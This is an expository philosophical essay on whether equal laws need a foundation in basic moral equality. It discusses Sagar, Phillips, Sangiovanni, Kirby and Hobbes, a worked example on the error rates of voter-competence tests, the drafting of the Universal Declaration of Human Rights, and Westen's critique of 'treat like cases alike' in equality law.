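The charge is stronger when an exclusion follows from the ground of equality itself. Some philosophers now deny that people with the most severe cognitive disabilities are persons, and they do so without lying about anyone's abilities or serving an economic interest. If autonomy is the only ground of equal status, excluding someone who will never be autonomous applies the theory correctly. Better evidence about disability will not always change that, so a defender of the theory has to find a second ground or accept the exclusion.

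### A fiction worth keeping

Paul Sagar also gave up looking for a shared property, but he offered a reason for keeping the commitment. According to Gilabert's (2024) review of Sagar's *Basic Equality*, Sagar surveyed the proposed foundations and found that none works, often because they exclude some human beings or include animals.

He then asked why so many people believe in equality anyway. Part of his answer is that human beings tend to divide the world into sharply separate kinds, each with its own essence. They still call a toothless, three-legged tiger a tiger, as if something inside it made it one. Applied to races or castes, this habit encourages people to see others as defective or barely human, and at its worst it has supported slavery and genocide. But people can also apply it to humanity as a whole and suppose that every human being has the same essence. The rest of his answer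 is historical. Christians taught that God made all people in his image, and a secular version of the idea became dominant after the Second World War, when liberal democracies wanted to distinguish themselves from fascism and communism. Movements of workers, women and colonised peoples developed the idea further.

Sagar believes that there is no human essence. He described basic equality as a "double fiction", in which we act as if there were a human essence and as if it alone decided people's fundamental worth. He thinks we should keep the fiction because societies immersed in it contain less cruelty and injustice. He also argued that the commitment can survive our knowing this, much as an audience can weep at a play without forgetting that it is a play. (Andrea Sangiovanni gives cruelty a different role, and explains equality directly by the wrong of treating people as inferiors.)

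Whether the fiction reduces cruelty is an empirical question, and the history Phillips collected makes it hard to answer. Frantz Fanon, the anticolonial writer from Martinique, complained that Europeans never stopped talking of Man while murdering men wherever they found them. Sagar could answer that those Europeans were not immersed in the fiction, since they did not extend it to the people they killed. But if a society counts as immersed only when it treats everyone well, immersed societies are less cruel by definition. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure belief in a common humanity separately from conduct.

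Encouraging people to think in essences may also be unwise, since the habit has done so much harm. If people gave it up altogether, racists would lose one of their tools. Sagar reasonably answers that people are disposed to think this way whether or not anyone encourages them, so it is better to direct the habit at humanity than at race. Phillips instead found his history parochial, because it treats the commitment as mainly Western and no older than the Second World War, whereas people have resisted hierarchy throughout recorded history.

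### Equality as a condition of recognition

Another version of the view draws on G. W. F. Hegel. Someone who believes, as Aristotle did, that some people are natural subordinates will reject the premises of the usual arguments for equality, so those arguments assume what they set out to prove. But refusing to justify equality does not explain why it seems objectively true to people who believe in it. The Hegelian proposal treats the commitment to equality as a social fact about modern liberal democracies. Like other social facts, such as a common language, it limits how people there can sensibly reason about politics.

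On its own, this might only defend whatever a society happens to believe. The proposal therefore includes the further claim that equal practices and institutions have a special value because they make reciprocal recognition possible. In Hegel's story of a master and a slave, the master wants recognition, but the slave's recognition is worth little to him because the master does not accept the slave's authority to give it. Equals can give each other more valuable recognition. If the engineer breaks a contract with her brother, he can demand in his own name that she keep it, and she owes him an answer. A servant with no legal standing would have to rely on her generosity.

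This explains what people gain from equality. It also gives an independent reason for the commitment, since reciprocal recognition would presumably be valuable even in a society that had never tried it. A believer in hierarchy could object that aristocrats already recognise one another and see no need to include their servants. The Hegelian can reply that the servants lose something, and that the aristocrats lose the chance of a real answer from most of the people around them. But recognition in this sense requires an ability to make claims and respond to them. Newborn babies can't do this, and Sesha may not be able to either, so the proposal needs another reason to include them.

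It is also unclear how firm the social fact is. In her opening chapter, *Not Yet Basic Equals*, Phillips cited a United Nations study of countries with over 80 percent of the world's population. It found that 91 percent of men and 86 percent of women held at least one bias against gender equality, such as the belief that men make better political leaders. The figure was 57 percent in the United States and 30 percent even in Sweden. A person can hold such a belief and still support equal votes, so the study doesn't show that most people reject basic equality. A Hegelian could add that the commitment lies mainly in laws and institutions rather than private opinions. Still, the figures make it risky to argue from what everyone in a modern democracy already accepts.

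### Can people withdraw the commitment?

Attinger (2023) thought that if Phillips is right, philosophers have been studying equality from the wrong perspective, but that Phillips glosses over many problems with her own. An obvious worry is that people can take back a commitment. France freed the slaves in its colonies five years after the Declaration of the Rights of Man, but Napoleon brought slavery back in 1802, and it lasted until 1848. If equality consists in a commitment, the freed slaves may seem to have stopped being equals when Napoleon changed the law.

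In practice, a belief in natural equality offers no better protection, since the Declaration itself had said that men are born free and equal. Phillips accepts that equality is insecure. She wrote that people have to keep making the commitment, and she considers it dangerously complacent to believe that equality can only advance.

A commitment can also bind the person who made it. Someone who promises to repay a loan cannot cancel the debt by changing their mind, because only the lender can release them. Similarly, a state that has promised its citizens equal protection may wrong them by withdrawing that protection, even under new rulers. But promises normally bind only those who make them, and only towards those who receive them. They explain what a state owes the people it has already recognised as equals, but not what it owed slaves, to whom it had promised nothing.

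Phillips describes equality as a claim as well as a commitment, so her account doesn't leave the excluded waiting for others to grant it. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, for example, rose up and demanded freedom that nobody had promised them, and many historians think their revolt forced the French decree of emancipation. But people also claim the right to rule over others, so asserting a claim to equality isn't enough to justify it.

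### What can one say to someone who disagrees?

If equality rests on a commitment, a bigot can commit to inequality instead. Phillips did not expect to win over active opponents of equality, and Sagar wrote mainly to reassure people who already believe in it. Gilabert noted that Sagar's argument will not move a bigot who is untroubled by cruelty and injustice.

Other theories probably would not move him either. Jefferson accepted that talent is no measure of rights, but went on owning slaves. Phillips cited the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought that human rights owe their influence less to proofs than to stories that help people see strangers as like themselves. She was willing to point out that other people also love their families and suffer pain, but objected to making their equality depend on these facts, since some people do not care about their families and some seem untroubled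 by pain.

This is a good answer about persuasion, but a defender of equality may also want to know whether the bigot is mistaken. The bigot, in turn, can ask what entitles the state to punish him if he acts on his views. Williams suggested in 1962 that anyone who treats people differently should have to give a relevant reason. Phillips found that useful as a challenge, but expected endless argument about which reasons are plausible.

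Many opponents of equal votes are not bigots. Mill wanted extra votes for the educated, and the philosopher Jason Brennan has recently suggested that democracies might benefit from an exam for voters. Brennan accepted that black and poor citizens would be under-represented at first, but did not think this refuted the idea. If such an opponent asks why the brother's vote should count for as much as his sister's, replying that we are committed to equality only repeats the position they are questioning. Phillips could instead point to the literacy tests and argue that it is unsafe to give governments the power to grade voters. That is a much better answer, and its premise is a fact about governments, not about the brother's abilities.

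### Who is included?

If people choose whom to treat as equals, they can choose badly. White men have often committed themselves to equality only with other white men. Phillips wants the commitment to cover all human beings, and thinks that common sense is enough to identify them. Someone born to human parents and living among other people is human, and nobody needs a DNA test to know this. Slave-owners called their slaves animals but knew that they were abusing human beings.

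Being human sounds like one more shared property, and therefore one more condition. Phillips acknowledged this tension and said she still worried about it. Her best defence is that being human determines only whom the commitment covers and is not the ground of anyone's equality. Similarly, a family may decide to give every child an equal share of an inheritance. Being a child of the family determines who gets a share, but the family need not see it as an achievement or as something that some children have more of than others.

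An example from the philosopher Rekha Nath makes this approach attractive. She imagines parents who have their severely disabled daughter sleep beside the family dogs, safely and comfortably, instead of in a bedroom with her siblings. Waldron explains the equal status of such children by the human potential they have tragically lost. Nath thinks the wrong is simpler to explain. The girl belongs in the bedroom because she is "one of us", a child born into a human community with its own norms about how to treat people. Phillips agrees with Nath.

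Appealing to membership works well for a child whom people already accept as one of the family, but including outsiders requires a reason to widen the group. It also doesn't explain the position of animals. In *Zoopolis*, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka proposed that domesticated animals should count as citizens, with humans representing their interests. They suspected that people find views like Phillips's appealing because they are determined to exclude animals. Phillips replied that theories which include animals for their resemblance to people usually demote the people who least resemble others, and that equality makes no sense without some line between humans and other animals. She also accepted much of the case against eating meat.

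In her reply, Phillips shows a risk in grading beings by their abilities, but doesn't explain why a commitment without any grading must stop at our own species. People could commit to protecting every creature that can suffer, without ranking any of them. She can say that such a commitment would be about protection from harm, not about living together as equals under shared laws. This distinction is sensible, but she includes babies, who do not take part in making laws either.

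### Would people stop being equals if nobody treated them as equals?

Sagar accepted that, on his view, if we all stopped seeing and treating one another as basic equals, "we will stop being basic equals". Gilabert objected that most believers in equality think slaves were the equals of their owners even when hardly anyone recognised it. On their view, our attitudes should reflect this equality instead of creating it.

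Gilabert traced the problem to relativism, the view that a moral claim is true only relative to the values of some person or group. Suppose one society holds, in line with its deepest values, that people ought to treat each other as equals, and another holds, in line with its own, that they ought not to. If each society's values make its claim true, both claims are true and they contradict each other. A relativist can avoid the contradiction by saying that equality is true *for* the first society and false *for* the second. But then the two societies no longer disagree, just as two people don't disagree when one says it is raining in London and the other says it is dry in Madrid. Gilabert thought that people who argue about equality plainly do disagree, since each thinks the other is mistaken.

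Macdonald's version of the view has a partial answer. If calling people equals is choosing a side, neither society is stating a fact, so the two do not contradict each other about the facts. They can still disagree, as two people do when one wants to abolish slavery and the other wants to keep it. Someone who has chosen equality can condemn a slave society even if everyone in it approves of slavery, because she is applying her own standards. But on this view she cannot say that the slave-owners have overlooked a truth. Gilabert would probably think that this leaves out the most important part of the disagreement. He favours the objectivist view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, and he considers it hasty to call the search for foundations a dead end when sustained work on it began so recently.

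A defender of commitment can give a fuller answer by separating people's status from the reasons for giving it to them. When Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, the people he re-enslaved lost their equal status in French law, and denying this would understate what he took from them. But their suffering and their owners' cruelty were as bad as they had been before emancipation in 1794. If those were reasons to free them then, they were still reasons after Napoleon restored slavery. On this account, equality is a status that people create, and they can have compelling reasons to create it even where nobody has yet done so.

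Phillips could accept most of this, since she never says that suffering matters only because we have decided it does. Sagar would find it harder to accept. Gilabert reads him as holding that moral judgements are right only when they match the attitudes of the people who make them, and that would apply to Sagar's own judgement that cruelty is a reason for equality.

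## Could equal laws be justified even if people were not moral equals?

If the sceptics are right and the engineer and her brother are not moral equals, the laws that treat them alike would lose one justification, but they might have others. A bus company charges every adult the same fare without supposing that its passengers have equal moral worth. A single fare is cheap to collect, and drivers can't use it to favour their friends. A legislature may have similar reasons for giving everyone the same legal status.

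### Rights without equal worth

People who doubt basic equality rarely want to abolish anyone's rights. They usually separate the claim that everyone has certain rights from the claim that everyone has the same worth. Torture is wrong because of what it does to the victim, so a lawyer could defend a brother's right against torture, and then his sister's, without comparing the two. The lawyer could do the same for their rights against assault, theft and imprisonment without trial.

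Steinhoff (2019) took this position in *Waldron on the “Basic Equality” of Hitler and Schweitzer*. He imagined Adolf Hitler and the philanthropic doctor Albert Schweitzer drowning beside a lifeboat whose occupant can save only one of them. She knows Hitler will never hurt anyone again. Steinhoff thought she should obviously save Schweitzer instead of tossing a coin, because Schweitzer has greater moral worth. Waldron had replied to an earlier version of the argument by saying that people who believe in equality may still punish Hitler or use force to stop him. Steinhoff answered that the rescuer does neither, because she does not intend Hitler's death as a punishment and there is no future harm to prevent.

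The example is less damaging to basic equality than Steinhoff believed, since Schweitzer may deserve rescue more on merit without having a higher basic status. But Steinhoff's second point does not depend on the lifeboat. Waldron had suggested that basic equality is what limits our treatment of terrorists and dictators. Steinhoff replied that a ten-dollar note is worth less than a hundred-dollar note without being worthless. Likewise, it can still be wrong to mistreat a being of lower worth. We should save Schweitzer before a cat, for example, but nobody infers from this that we may kill cats for fun.

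This secures some rights for everyone, but not the same rights. Even identical rights may protect people very little. If everyone's only right were to enslave whoever they defeated in a fight, rights would be equal in a society of masters and slaves.

*Human rights and equality* applies a similar argument to international law. The philosopher Allen Buchanan had argued that the international human rights system expresses a commitment to equal status. The system gives everyone rights with the same content and weight, obliges states to make those rights effective, guarantees equality before the law, and forbids discrimination by race and gender. The chapter replies that most of these features show only that the same rules cover everyone. In David Miller's example, lords and servants could equally hold a right to a chicken in the pot every Sunday and still remain lords and servants. Philosophers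 who derive human rights from human status mostly rely on that status being *high*, and their arguments do not depend on its being *equal*.

The thesis *Moral Equality* defends the view that people are neither equal nor unequal in value, so that legal and political equality need not depend on moral equality. In *Wrongful Discrimination Without Equal, Basic Moral Status*, Lippert-Rasmussen proposed two explanations of why discrimination would be wrong even if people were not moral equals. He has also described two views of moral status that would rule out racist and sexist hierarchies without making everyone equal. On the first view, people's statuses are incommensurable, meaning none is higher than, lower than or equal to another. On the second, statuses may differ, but everyone's is above a sufficient level.

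Incommensurability removes a reason for ranking the siblings, but it does not require anyone to treat them alike. A city council that cannot rank music against painting may still spend more on music. Similarly, if everyone is above a sufficient level, everyone has a claim to whatever that level brings, but people further above it might claim something extra. An argument for equal laws must therefore include a reason to give people the *same* rights, and that reason need not concern their worth.

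### The cruelty of treating people as inferiors

In *Humanity without Dignity*, Andrea Sangiovanni argues that we should treat people as equals because it is wrong to treat them as inferiors, and he explains that wrong without assuming that they have equal worth. Most people would say the reverse, that we must not treat others as inferiors because they are our equals.

Hierarchy is not always wrong. For example, a conductor directs an orchestra without wronging the violinists. Sangiovanni therefore looked at five kinds of treatment that usually are wrong: dehumanising people, treating them as children, treating them as objects, using them as mere instruments, and stigmatising them. He found the same wrong in all five and called it *social cruelty*. It is the unauthorised and harmful use of someone's vulnerability to attack or destroy their ability to develop and maintain an integral sense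 of self.

Suppose a clerk in a benefits office asks a man's sister every question about him, reads his file aloud to the queue and jokes about his spelling. He may get his full benefit and suffer no physical harm. But people depend on others for their sense of who they are, and they need some control over what others see. If officials treat him like this for years, he may come to see himself as they do. Sangiovanni thinks a stable sense of self is part of nearly everything that makes a life go well, so our interest in keeping one is strong enough to give other people duties.

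These duties have clear consequences for law. When Texas reserved its law school for white students, it denied Sweatt a place and stigmatised him. A statute giving the engineer two votes would make it official that her brother's judgement counts for less, even though it would not insult him to his face. Whether that is cruel probably depends on how people in his society treat those with low official standing. Sangiovanni distinguishes an insult from an attack that belongs to a wider social pattern or undermines what a person needs to maintain a sense of self.

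Sangiovanni's theory relies on a vulnerability that people share, and therefore on the capacity for a sense of self that makes them vulnerable. People have both to different degrees. Sangiovanni accepts this because, on his view, the capacity exposes people to harm but does not give them worth. A bus driver should take more care with a passenger who has brittle bones, but nobody thinks that this passenger ranks above the others. Similarly, a person with a fragile sense of self may be owed more protection without having a higher status.

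That is a good answer to the argument from variation as far as ranking goes, but it does not explain why the resulting duties should be *equal*. Sangiovanni relies here on Carter's idea of opacity respect, so he faces the same objection that this duty might be stronger towards some people than others. The theory also has trouble with scope, because a newborn baby has no developed sense of self for anyone to attack. Sangiovanni gives a lesser *basic* moral status to any being with a conscious view of what matters to it, but he reserves equal status for those who can suffer social cruelty.

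Floris (2020), in *Two concerns about the rejection of social cruelty*, objected that the account has disturbing implications for beings with basic moral status, and that it may miss some violations of moral equality. In another article he described a man, Jack, who must break either John's arm or a canary's wing, or else five people will die. Jack has nothing against John and is not attacking his sense of self, so neither choice would be socially cruel. Floris argued that if Jack may not consider whether John has greater worth than the canary, he will have to toss a coin.

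Sangiovanni could reply that a broken arm does more damage to John's life than a broken wing does to the canary's. Floris anticipated this reply and said that it explains the difference by John's capacities rather than by the wrong. Floris's objection shows that Sangiovanni can't explain everything by starting from wrongs, but not that he must rank John above the canary. It is possible to compare harms without ranking the worth of those who suffer them, as Singer does.

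Floris's other argument concerns rights. If an executive named Thomas sends his assistant Susan abusive emails, he damages something of great value to her. Floris asked why this means that he *wrongs* her, rather than merely doing something wrong. If God forbids theft, for example, one could hold that a thief wrongs God and not the owner. Floris concluded that Thomas owes Susan better treatment only if she matters for her own sake, and that this brings back the appeal to a valuable property.

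He is probably right that Susan must matter for her own sake, but Sangiovanni already grants this to every being to which things matter. A being can matter for its own sake without mattering equally, so Sangiovanni's theory can explain what Thomas did to Susan without assuming equal worth, though it must still assume that she has some moral status.

### No one is by nature another's ruler

When people call one another equals, they may be talking about authority rather than worth. Kirby distinguished *equal worth*, the claim that each person's good has the same moral importance, from *equal authority*, the claim that no one is under anyone else's natural authority. By authority he meant the right to rule, the ability to give someone a decisive reason to do something by deciding that they should do it. Authority is natural, or in his term fundamental, if it does not come from consent or delegation.

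The engineer may know better than her brother how he should spend his wages. If she tells him to save more, he might be wise to listen, but he doesn't have to obey. Plato and Aristotle thought that those who best understood the ends of life were entitled to rule. Kirby traced the opposite view partly to the breakdown of religious unity in Europe. Once Christians disagreed about which church knew God's will, they could no longer agree on whom God had chosen to govern. Some concluded that God had given everyone reason and expected them to follow it. Locke said he meant equality "in respect of jurisdiction or dominion one over another".

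Equal authority does not depend on equal worth. Suppose an angel's happiness mattered ten times as much as ours. We might have to make sacrifices for the angel, but it would not follow that the angel had the right to give us orders. Conversely, a benevolent expert could count everyone's good equally and conclude that they would all be better off if she governed them without their consent. Kirby argued that theorists who start from equal worth find it almost impossible to rule this out, because they judge a government by the good it does.

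This gives the brother a better reply to supporters of double votes for graduates. He can ask why his sister's wisdom should give her more power over him than he has over her, without claiming to be as wise as she is. The same thought explains why the law should bind officials, since a minister who isn't a natural superior needs legal authority for what he does to other people.

Equal authority does not by itself establish equal votes. Kirby described a *liberal* version of equal authority, on which each person has authority over herself alone, and a *democratic* version, on which everyone has an equal right to make laws for all. They cannot both describe people's natural authority, but free individuals could use their authority over themselves to set up a democracy. They could also authorise an absolute monarch, as Hobbes thought, or agree to give graduates extra votes, as Mill's citizens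 might. An argument for equal votes has to show that such an agreement would be unreasonable, or that nobody may claim a larger share of power without a real agreement.

Equal authority also depends on a fact about people, that they can direct their own lives. Locke thought young children could not, so he gave their parents authority over them until they reached the age of reason. Adults who cannot make decisions raise the same difficulty. It is also hard to say why people have equal authority. Locke relied on God's will and Kant on a theory of reason outside experience. Kirby pointed out that modern liberals who avoid both have often ended up treating equal authority as an assumption of contemporary culture.

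### Equal because dangerous

Thomas Hobbes's argument in *Leviathan* (1651), published just after the English Civil War, does not depend on people having equal worth. He held that people are roughly equal because the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. Without a government, everyone therefore lives in fear and would gain from a peace that the others would also accept.

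Hobbes added an argument for readers who were not convinced that nature had made people equal. People *think* themselves equal, he wrote, and will make peace only on equal terms, so anyone who wants peace must acknowledge them as equals. This argument requires only that people are proud enough to refuse worse terms and strong enough for their refusal to matter.

A simple bargaining model shows that the argument depends on what each side could get by fighting. Suppose that peace is worth 20 units in total, and that each side gets what it could win by fighting plus half of what peace adds. If each sibling would get 4 from fighting, peace adds 12, and each ends up with 4 + 6 = 10. If the sister would get 6 from fighting and the brother 2, peace still adds 12, but she gets 12 and he gets 8. If she could take all 20 without his cooperation, peace adds nothing to divide, and she has no reason to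 offer him anything.

Equal terms thus depend on roughly equal power to harm or to withhold help. That power is also a shared capacity, and people have it to very different degrees. European settlers with guns could often impose their terms on the peoples whose land they took. In 1751 the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist or to make us feel their resentment. He thought we would be obliged to treat them gently out of humanity, but would have no duties of justice toward them.

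Babies and people with profound disabilities are in the position of Hume's creatures. A follower of Hobbes can say that their families would fight for them, which is often true. But the law would then protect Sesha because someone might avenge her, and it would not protect an orphan with no friends. Few people would accept this as an explanation of why it is wrong to hurt an orphan.

Hobbes offered an independent reason for impartial courts. He told sovereigns to administer justice equally to rich and poor, because impunity makes the powerful insolent, and their insolence causes hatred that can ruin the state. This remains a serious argument against letting a minister's son escape a charge of assault. However, it did not lead Hobbes to full equality before the law, since he held that the sovereign was not subject to the civil laws. Most defenders of the principle would consider holding rulers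 to the law its most important application.

### Who would do the measuring?

Laws that depend on people's abilities need officials to judge those abilities, and officials make mistakes. In Lipshitz's Knowersville a chip gives a perfect reading of moral status, but real governments have to use examinations, interviews and medical reports.

Suppose that 50 of a town's 1,000 adults lack some capacity that voters are supposed to need. The town introduces a test that is right 90 percent of the time, both for people who have the capacity and for people who lack it. It produces these results:

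| | Lack the capacity | Have the capacity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fail the test | 45 | 95 |
| Pass the test | 5 | 855 |

The town takes the vote from 140 people, and 95 of them, or 68 percent, are competent. Most people in the town are competent, so even a small error rate among competent people produces many mistakes. Giving every adult the vote would avoid all 95 mistakes, but it would also let 45 more people vote who lack the capacity.

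Whether that cost is worth paying depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *b* be the harm that the town avoids when it excludes someone who lacks the capacity, and *c* the harm it does when it excludes someone competent. The test does more good than harm only if

45*b* > 95*c*,

which means that *b* must be more than about 2.1 times *c*. One ill-considered vote rarely changes an election, while a competent adult who loses the vote loses a share in political power and suffers a public humiliation. For voting, *b* is therefore probably much smaller than *c*.

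The balance is different for driving licences. An incompetent driver may kill someone, so *b* is large. A competent driver who fails on a bad day can take the test again, so *c* is small. The examiner also watches the candidate drive, whereas nobody has devised a similar test of good voting. The argument therefore avoids the mistake of supporting a universal right to drive.

Better testing also weakens the case for a universal rule. If the town's test were right 99 percent of the time, it would fail about 50 people correctly and about 10 wrongly, so only about one in six of those excluded would be competent. Retesting has a similar effect. If people who failed the town's existing test could take another of the same quality, and errors on the two tests were independent, only about 10 competent people would fail both. Officials could also use the existing test only on people who they already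 had serious evidence lacked the capacity. If they tested 100 such people, and half did lack it, they would fail 45 correctly and 5 wrongly. This is one reason guardianship law, which applies to selected individuals, needs a separate defence.

Besides making honest mistakes, the people in charge of the test may skew it to win the election. Suppose that half of the 950 competent adults support the government and half oppose it. If examiners wrongly fail 4 percent of the supporters and 16 percent of the opponents, they exclude 19 supporters and 76 opponents. The total is again 95, so inspectors who checked only the overall error rate would find nothing unusual, even though the opposition had lost 57 more votes than the government. The literacy tests in southern American states show that this danger is real.

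Graduates' votes are a harder case, since officials can check a degree certificate without judging anyone's mind. But a degree is an unreliable guide to political judgement, because many graduates know little about politics and many people without degrees know a lot. Governments also influence who gets to university, so a ruling party could still shape the electorate, though more slowly.

This argument doesn't assume that people have equal abilities. It depends on facts about the accuracy of tests, the harm mistakes do and the motives of officials, all of which can change. Oddly, the 50 people who lack the capacity keep their votes because taking them away would endanger the other 950, not because anyone owes them a vote. If someone's incapacity is beyond doubt, as with a person in a permanent coma, fear of error gives no reason to treat that person as having the capacity.

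### Agreeing on the rule but not the reason

A Christian and an atheist can support the same equal laws for different reasons. So might a follower of Hobbes who fears civil war, or someone who distrusts anyone appointed to test people's capacities. The usual example of such an agreement is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948.

In 1947 UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organisation, asked thinkers around the world about the basis of human rights. According to UNESCO's account, Jacques Havet, who coordinated the survey, believed the replies represented "nearly all the world's national groups and nearly all ideological approaches". The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain wrote the introduction to *Human Rights* (1949), UNESCO's collection of the replies. He recalled that champions of violently opposed ideologies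 had drawn up a common list of rights, and that they said they agreed on condition that no one asked them why. Maritain thought the reasons mattered and believed his own were correct, but he also thought people could agree on practical conclusions without first agreeing on a theory.

The story can mislead readers about how the Declaration came about. Maritain was not directly involved in making it, as Moyn pointed out in *On the champions of human rights*. The delegates who were involved did ask one another why. They included the Chinese philosopher and diplomat P. C. Chang and the Lebanese philosopher Charles Malik. In *P.C. Chang and Charles Malik*, Roth considered their differences fruitful.

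The delegates' disagreement over Article 1 concerned the same question that divides philosophers of equality. The draft in the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Synopsis of the Texts of the Draft Declaration on Human Rights* (1948) declared all men free and equal and described them as "endowed by nature with reason and conscience". UN records quoted in National History Day's *The Origin of Human Rights* show that Brazil wanted to add that they were created in the image of God, but withdrew its amendment. Other delegates objected to "by nature", and a majority voted to delete it. According to Columbia University's *Article 1*, Chang then proposed cutting the reference to reason and conscience. Malik wanted to keep it because he thought the article should mention what distinguishes human beings from animals. The Soviet delegate Pavlov pointed out that the text could mention reason and conscience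 without saying who had provided them.

The final article therefore leaves out both God and nature but keeps two capacities. It declares that all human beings are "born free and equal in dignity and rights", and then that they have reason and conscience and should act towards one another in a spirit of brotherhood. No "because" connects these capacities to equality. A reader may take reason and conscience as the ground of equal rights, but they could instead explain why human beings can have duties of brotherhood. Malik's own argument was about scope, specifically the boundary between humans and animals. The delegates avoided choosing a theory by leaving the connection open, but they still mentioned shared capacities, so the Declaration is not an example of equality declared without them.

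The agreement also had limits. Forty-eight states voted for the Declaration and none voted against, but eight abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. South Africa had just elected a government committed to apartheid. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. The Declaration was not a treaty, so the states that voted for it promised little that a court could enforce.

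Rawls and the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein later gave more precise accounts of agreement without a shared theory. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls described an *overlapping consensus*, in which citizens with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. He contrasted it with a truce, which lasts only while neither side is strong enough to break it. If the Christian and the atheist both sincerely believe in equal votes, neither will abandon them after gaining a majority, though the follower of Hobbes might.

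Sunstein's *incompletely theorized agreements* usually concern more particular matters. Judges who disagree about the nature of equality may all agree that the police must not break up black citizens' demonstrations while allowing white citizens' demonstrations. They can give a modest reason, such as that the marchers' colour has no bearing on public order, without offering a deeper one. Sunstein thought that this let people with deep disagreements live together and show each other respect, because a court can rule against someone without rejecting their fundamental beliefs.

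These agreements don't have to be based on a shared capacity, but they do require people who already support the rule for some reason. Rawls's consensus includes only *reasonable* citizens, who regard one another as free and equal and are willing to propose fair terms. He was not trying to convert people who reject equality. Agreement can also fail when it is most needed. Judges who agree about the demonstrators may disagree about whether a university can prefer minority applicants, and then they have to ask what equality is for.

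### Basic rights, or everything the law does?

These arguments are strongest where the law gives everyone the same simple protection. Suppose someone proposed a heavier sentence for assaulting the engineer than for assaulting her brother, on the grounds that she is worth more. Courts would have to hear evidence about each victim's merits, and they would make mistakes. Rich victims would hire experts, and with every light sentence a court would publicly declare how little the victim was worth. These are good reasons to reject the proposal even if the engineer is worth more than her brother.

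Equal votes also have a fairly strong defence. The brother is not his sister's natural subject, officials can't be trusted to grade him, and an official lower grade might well be cruel. A supporter of extra votes for graduates could answer each point separately, for example by keeping the grading simple and describing the extra vote as an office instead of an honour, but would find it harder to answer all three at once. Still, this defence would not persuade someone who thinks better government is worth a small risk of abuse.

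Protection is less secure for people who cannot threaten anyone, direct their own lives or suffer an attack on their sense of self. People may agree on a rule that protects every human being, which would include them. The argument that each victim's suffering gives him or her a claim can include them too. But neither approach guarantees that their claim is as strong as anyone else's.

The arguments justify even less equality when the law distributes benefits. *Human rights and equality* notes that the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights promises an "adequate" standard of living, not an equal one, and requires free education only at primary level. A state could meet these standards while leaving large inequalities of wealth and social standing. Relational egalitarians would object to the inequalities of standing, but Waldron holds that their ideal itself requires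 basic equality.

Suppose a government has to close one of two hospitals that serve the same number of people and cost the same to run. It closes the one in the brother's town because the minister counts the health of less educated people half as much as everyone else's. Nobody loses the vote, and the remaining hospital admits patients from both towns on the same terms. The government has not tested anyone's abilities, and if the minister keeps his reasoning secret, he has not publicly humiliated anyone either. The people of the brother's town can still complain that the minister should have given their interests the same weight as other people's. To justify that complaint they need something close to the equal concern that Dworkin thought fundamental, and arguments about bad tests, dangerous neighbours and natural rulers do not provide it.

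## Do courts and treaties make equal treatment depend on likeness?

A lawyer for the brother's town could argue that its residents are like those of the other town in every way relevant to hospital care. Aristotle gave this argument its classic form in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, writing that quarrels arise when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. Lawyers usually state it as the rule that governments and courts should treat like cases alike. But the minister could accept that rule, because he believes that the health of educated people matters more and so doesn't think the two towns are alike.

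### Is the rule about like cases empty?

In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), Peter Westen argued that the rule of treating like cases alike has no content of its own. Any two people are alike in some respects and different in others, so a court can't apply the rule until it has some other standard for deciding which likenesses matter. Once it has that standard, it no longer needs the rule. Suppose the standard is that every adult citizen may vote. If an engineer and her brother are both adult citizens, both may vote. Adding that they are equals, and that equals should have equal rights, changes neither result. Westen thought that talk of equality tends to cause confusion and that lawyers should give it up.

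The law school that rejected Sweatt illustrates his point. It treated like applicants alike, if race was the likeness that mattered. Condemning it requires the further judgement that race is no reason to keep someone out of law school. William Cohen, in *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland*, accepted that at least some equal protection decisions make sense only if one draws on constitutional values from outside the idea of equality.

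Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 1983 that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is not enough by itself. He argued that without some principle of equality, we would not know that a difference in treatment matters. When a government keeps one town's hospital open and closes another's, people who believe in equality want a reason for the difference, while someone without that belief could judge each decision separately.

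Requiring reasons for unequal treatment also helps when neither side has a good one. Zuolo objected to presuming that lives are equally valuable, because a person with no evidence either way should suspend judgement. A philosopher can sensibly do that, but a judge has to decide for one of the parties. Any rule about the burden of proof will favour somebody, and a presumption of equality puts the burden on whoever wants to treat people differently. The presumption still needs a scope, since a zoo doesn't have to justify to a court why it confines elephants but not visitors.

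In *How Empty Is the Idea of Equality*, Kent Greenawalt (1983) argued that even the bare rule that like cases should be treated alike has some moral force. He also objected that Westen had refused to count more substantive principles as principles of equality. Equal concern is one such principle, and it has definite consequences, since it forbids the minister to count one town's health at half weight. Westen could rewrite it as each resident's right to have their health counted at full weight. But "full weight" means the weight given to other people's health, so the rewritten right still contains a comparison.

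Westen's argument works best for standards that apply to each person separately, such as the law against assault, and less well for standards that Waldron called comparative. Suppose that traffic wardens fine every illegally parked car in the brother's street and ignore those in hers. He broke the rule and paid the prescribed fine, so his only complaint is that other people went free. The wardens could resolve that complaint by fining everyone who parks illegally or by fining no one, but fining everyone would not satisfy a right not to pay. Westen could say that the brother has a separate right not to be singled out because of where he lives, but singling him out means treating him differently from others.

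### How judges compare people

Canadian judges once applied literally the rule that like cases should be treated alike. In 1979 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a pregnant woman's claim to ordinary unemployment benefits, reasoning that the law treated everyone in the class of pregnant persons alike. A judge who reasons this way can defend almost any law by choosing a suitable class.

The Supreme Court of Canada changed its approach in *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia* (1989). Mark Andrews, a British subject living permanently in Canada, met every requirement for practising law in the province except citizenship. Justice McIntyre rejected the "similarly situated" test because it leaves out the nature of the law in question. He pointed out that it could be used to justify racial segregation and Hitler's Nuremberg laws, which treated all Jews similarly. He held instead that a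 claimant must show a disadvantage based on a personal characteristic listed in the Canadian Charter, such as race, sex or mental disability, or on a comparable one. The government must then justify the law.

The court struck down the citizenship requirement by four votes to two. McIntyre dissented because he thought the province had justified its rule, but the majority broadly accepted his account of equality. Sharpe and Roach, in *The Supreme Court Speaks*, consider that account the most significant part of the case.

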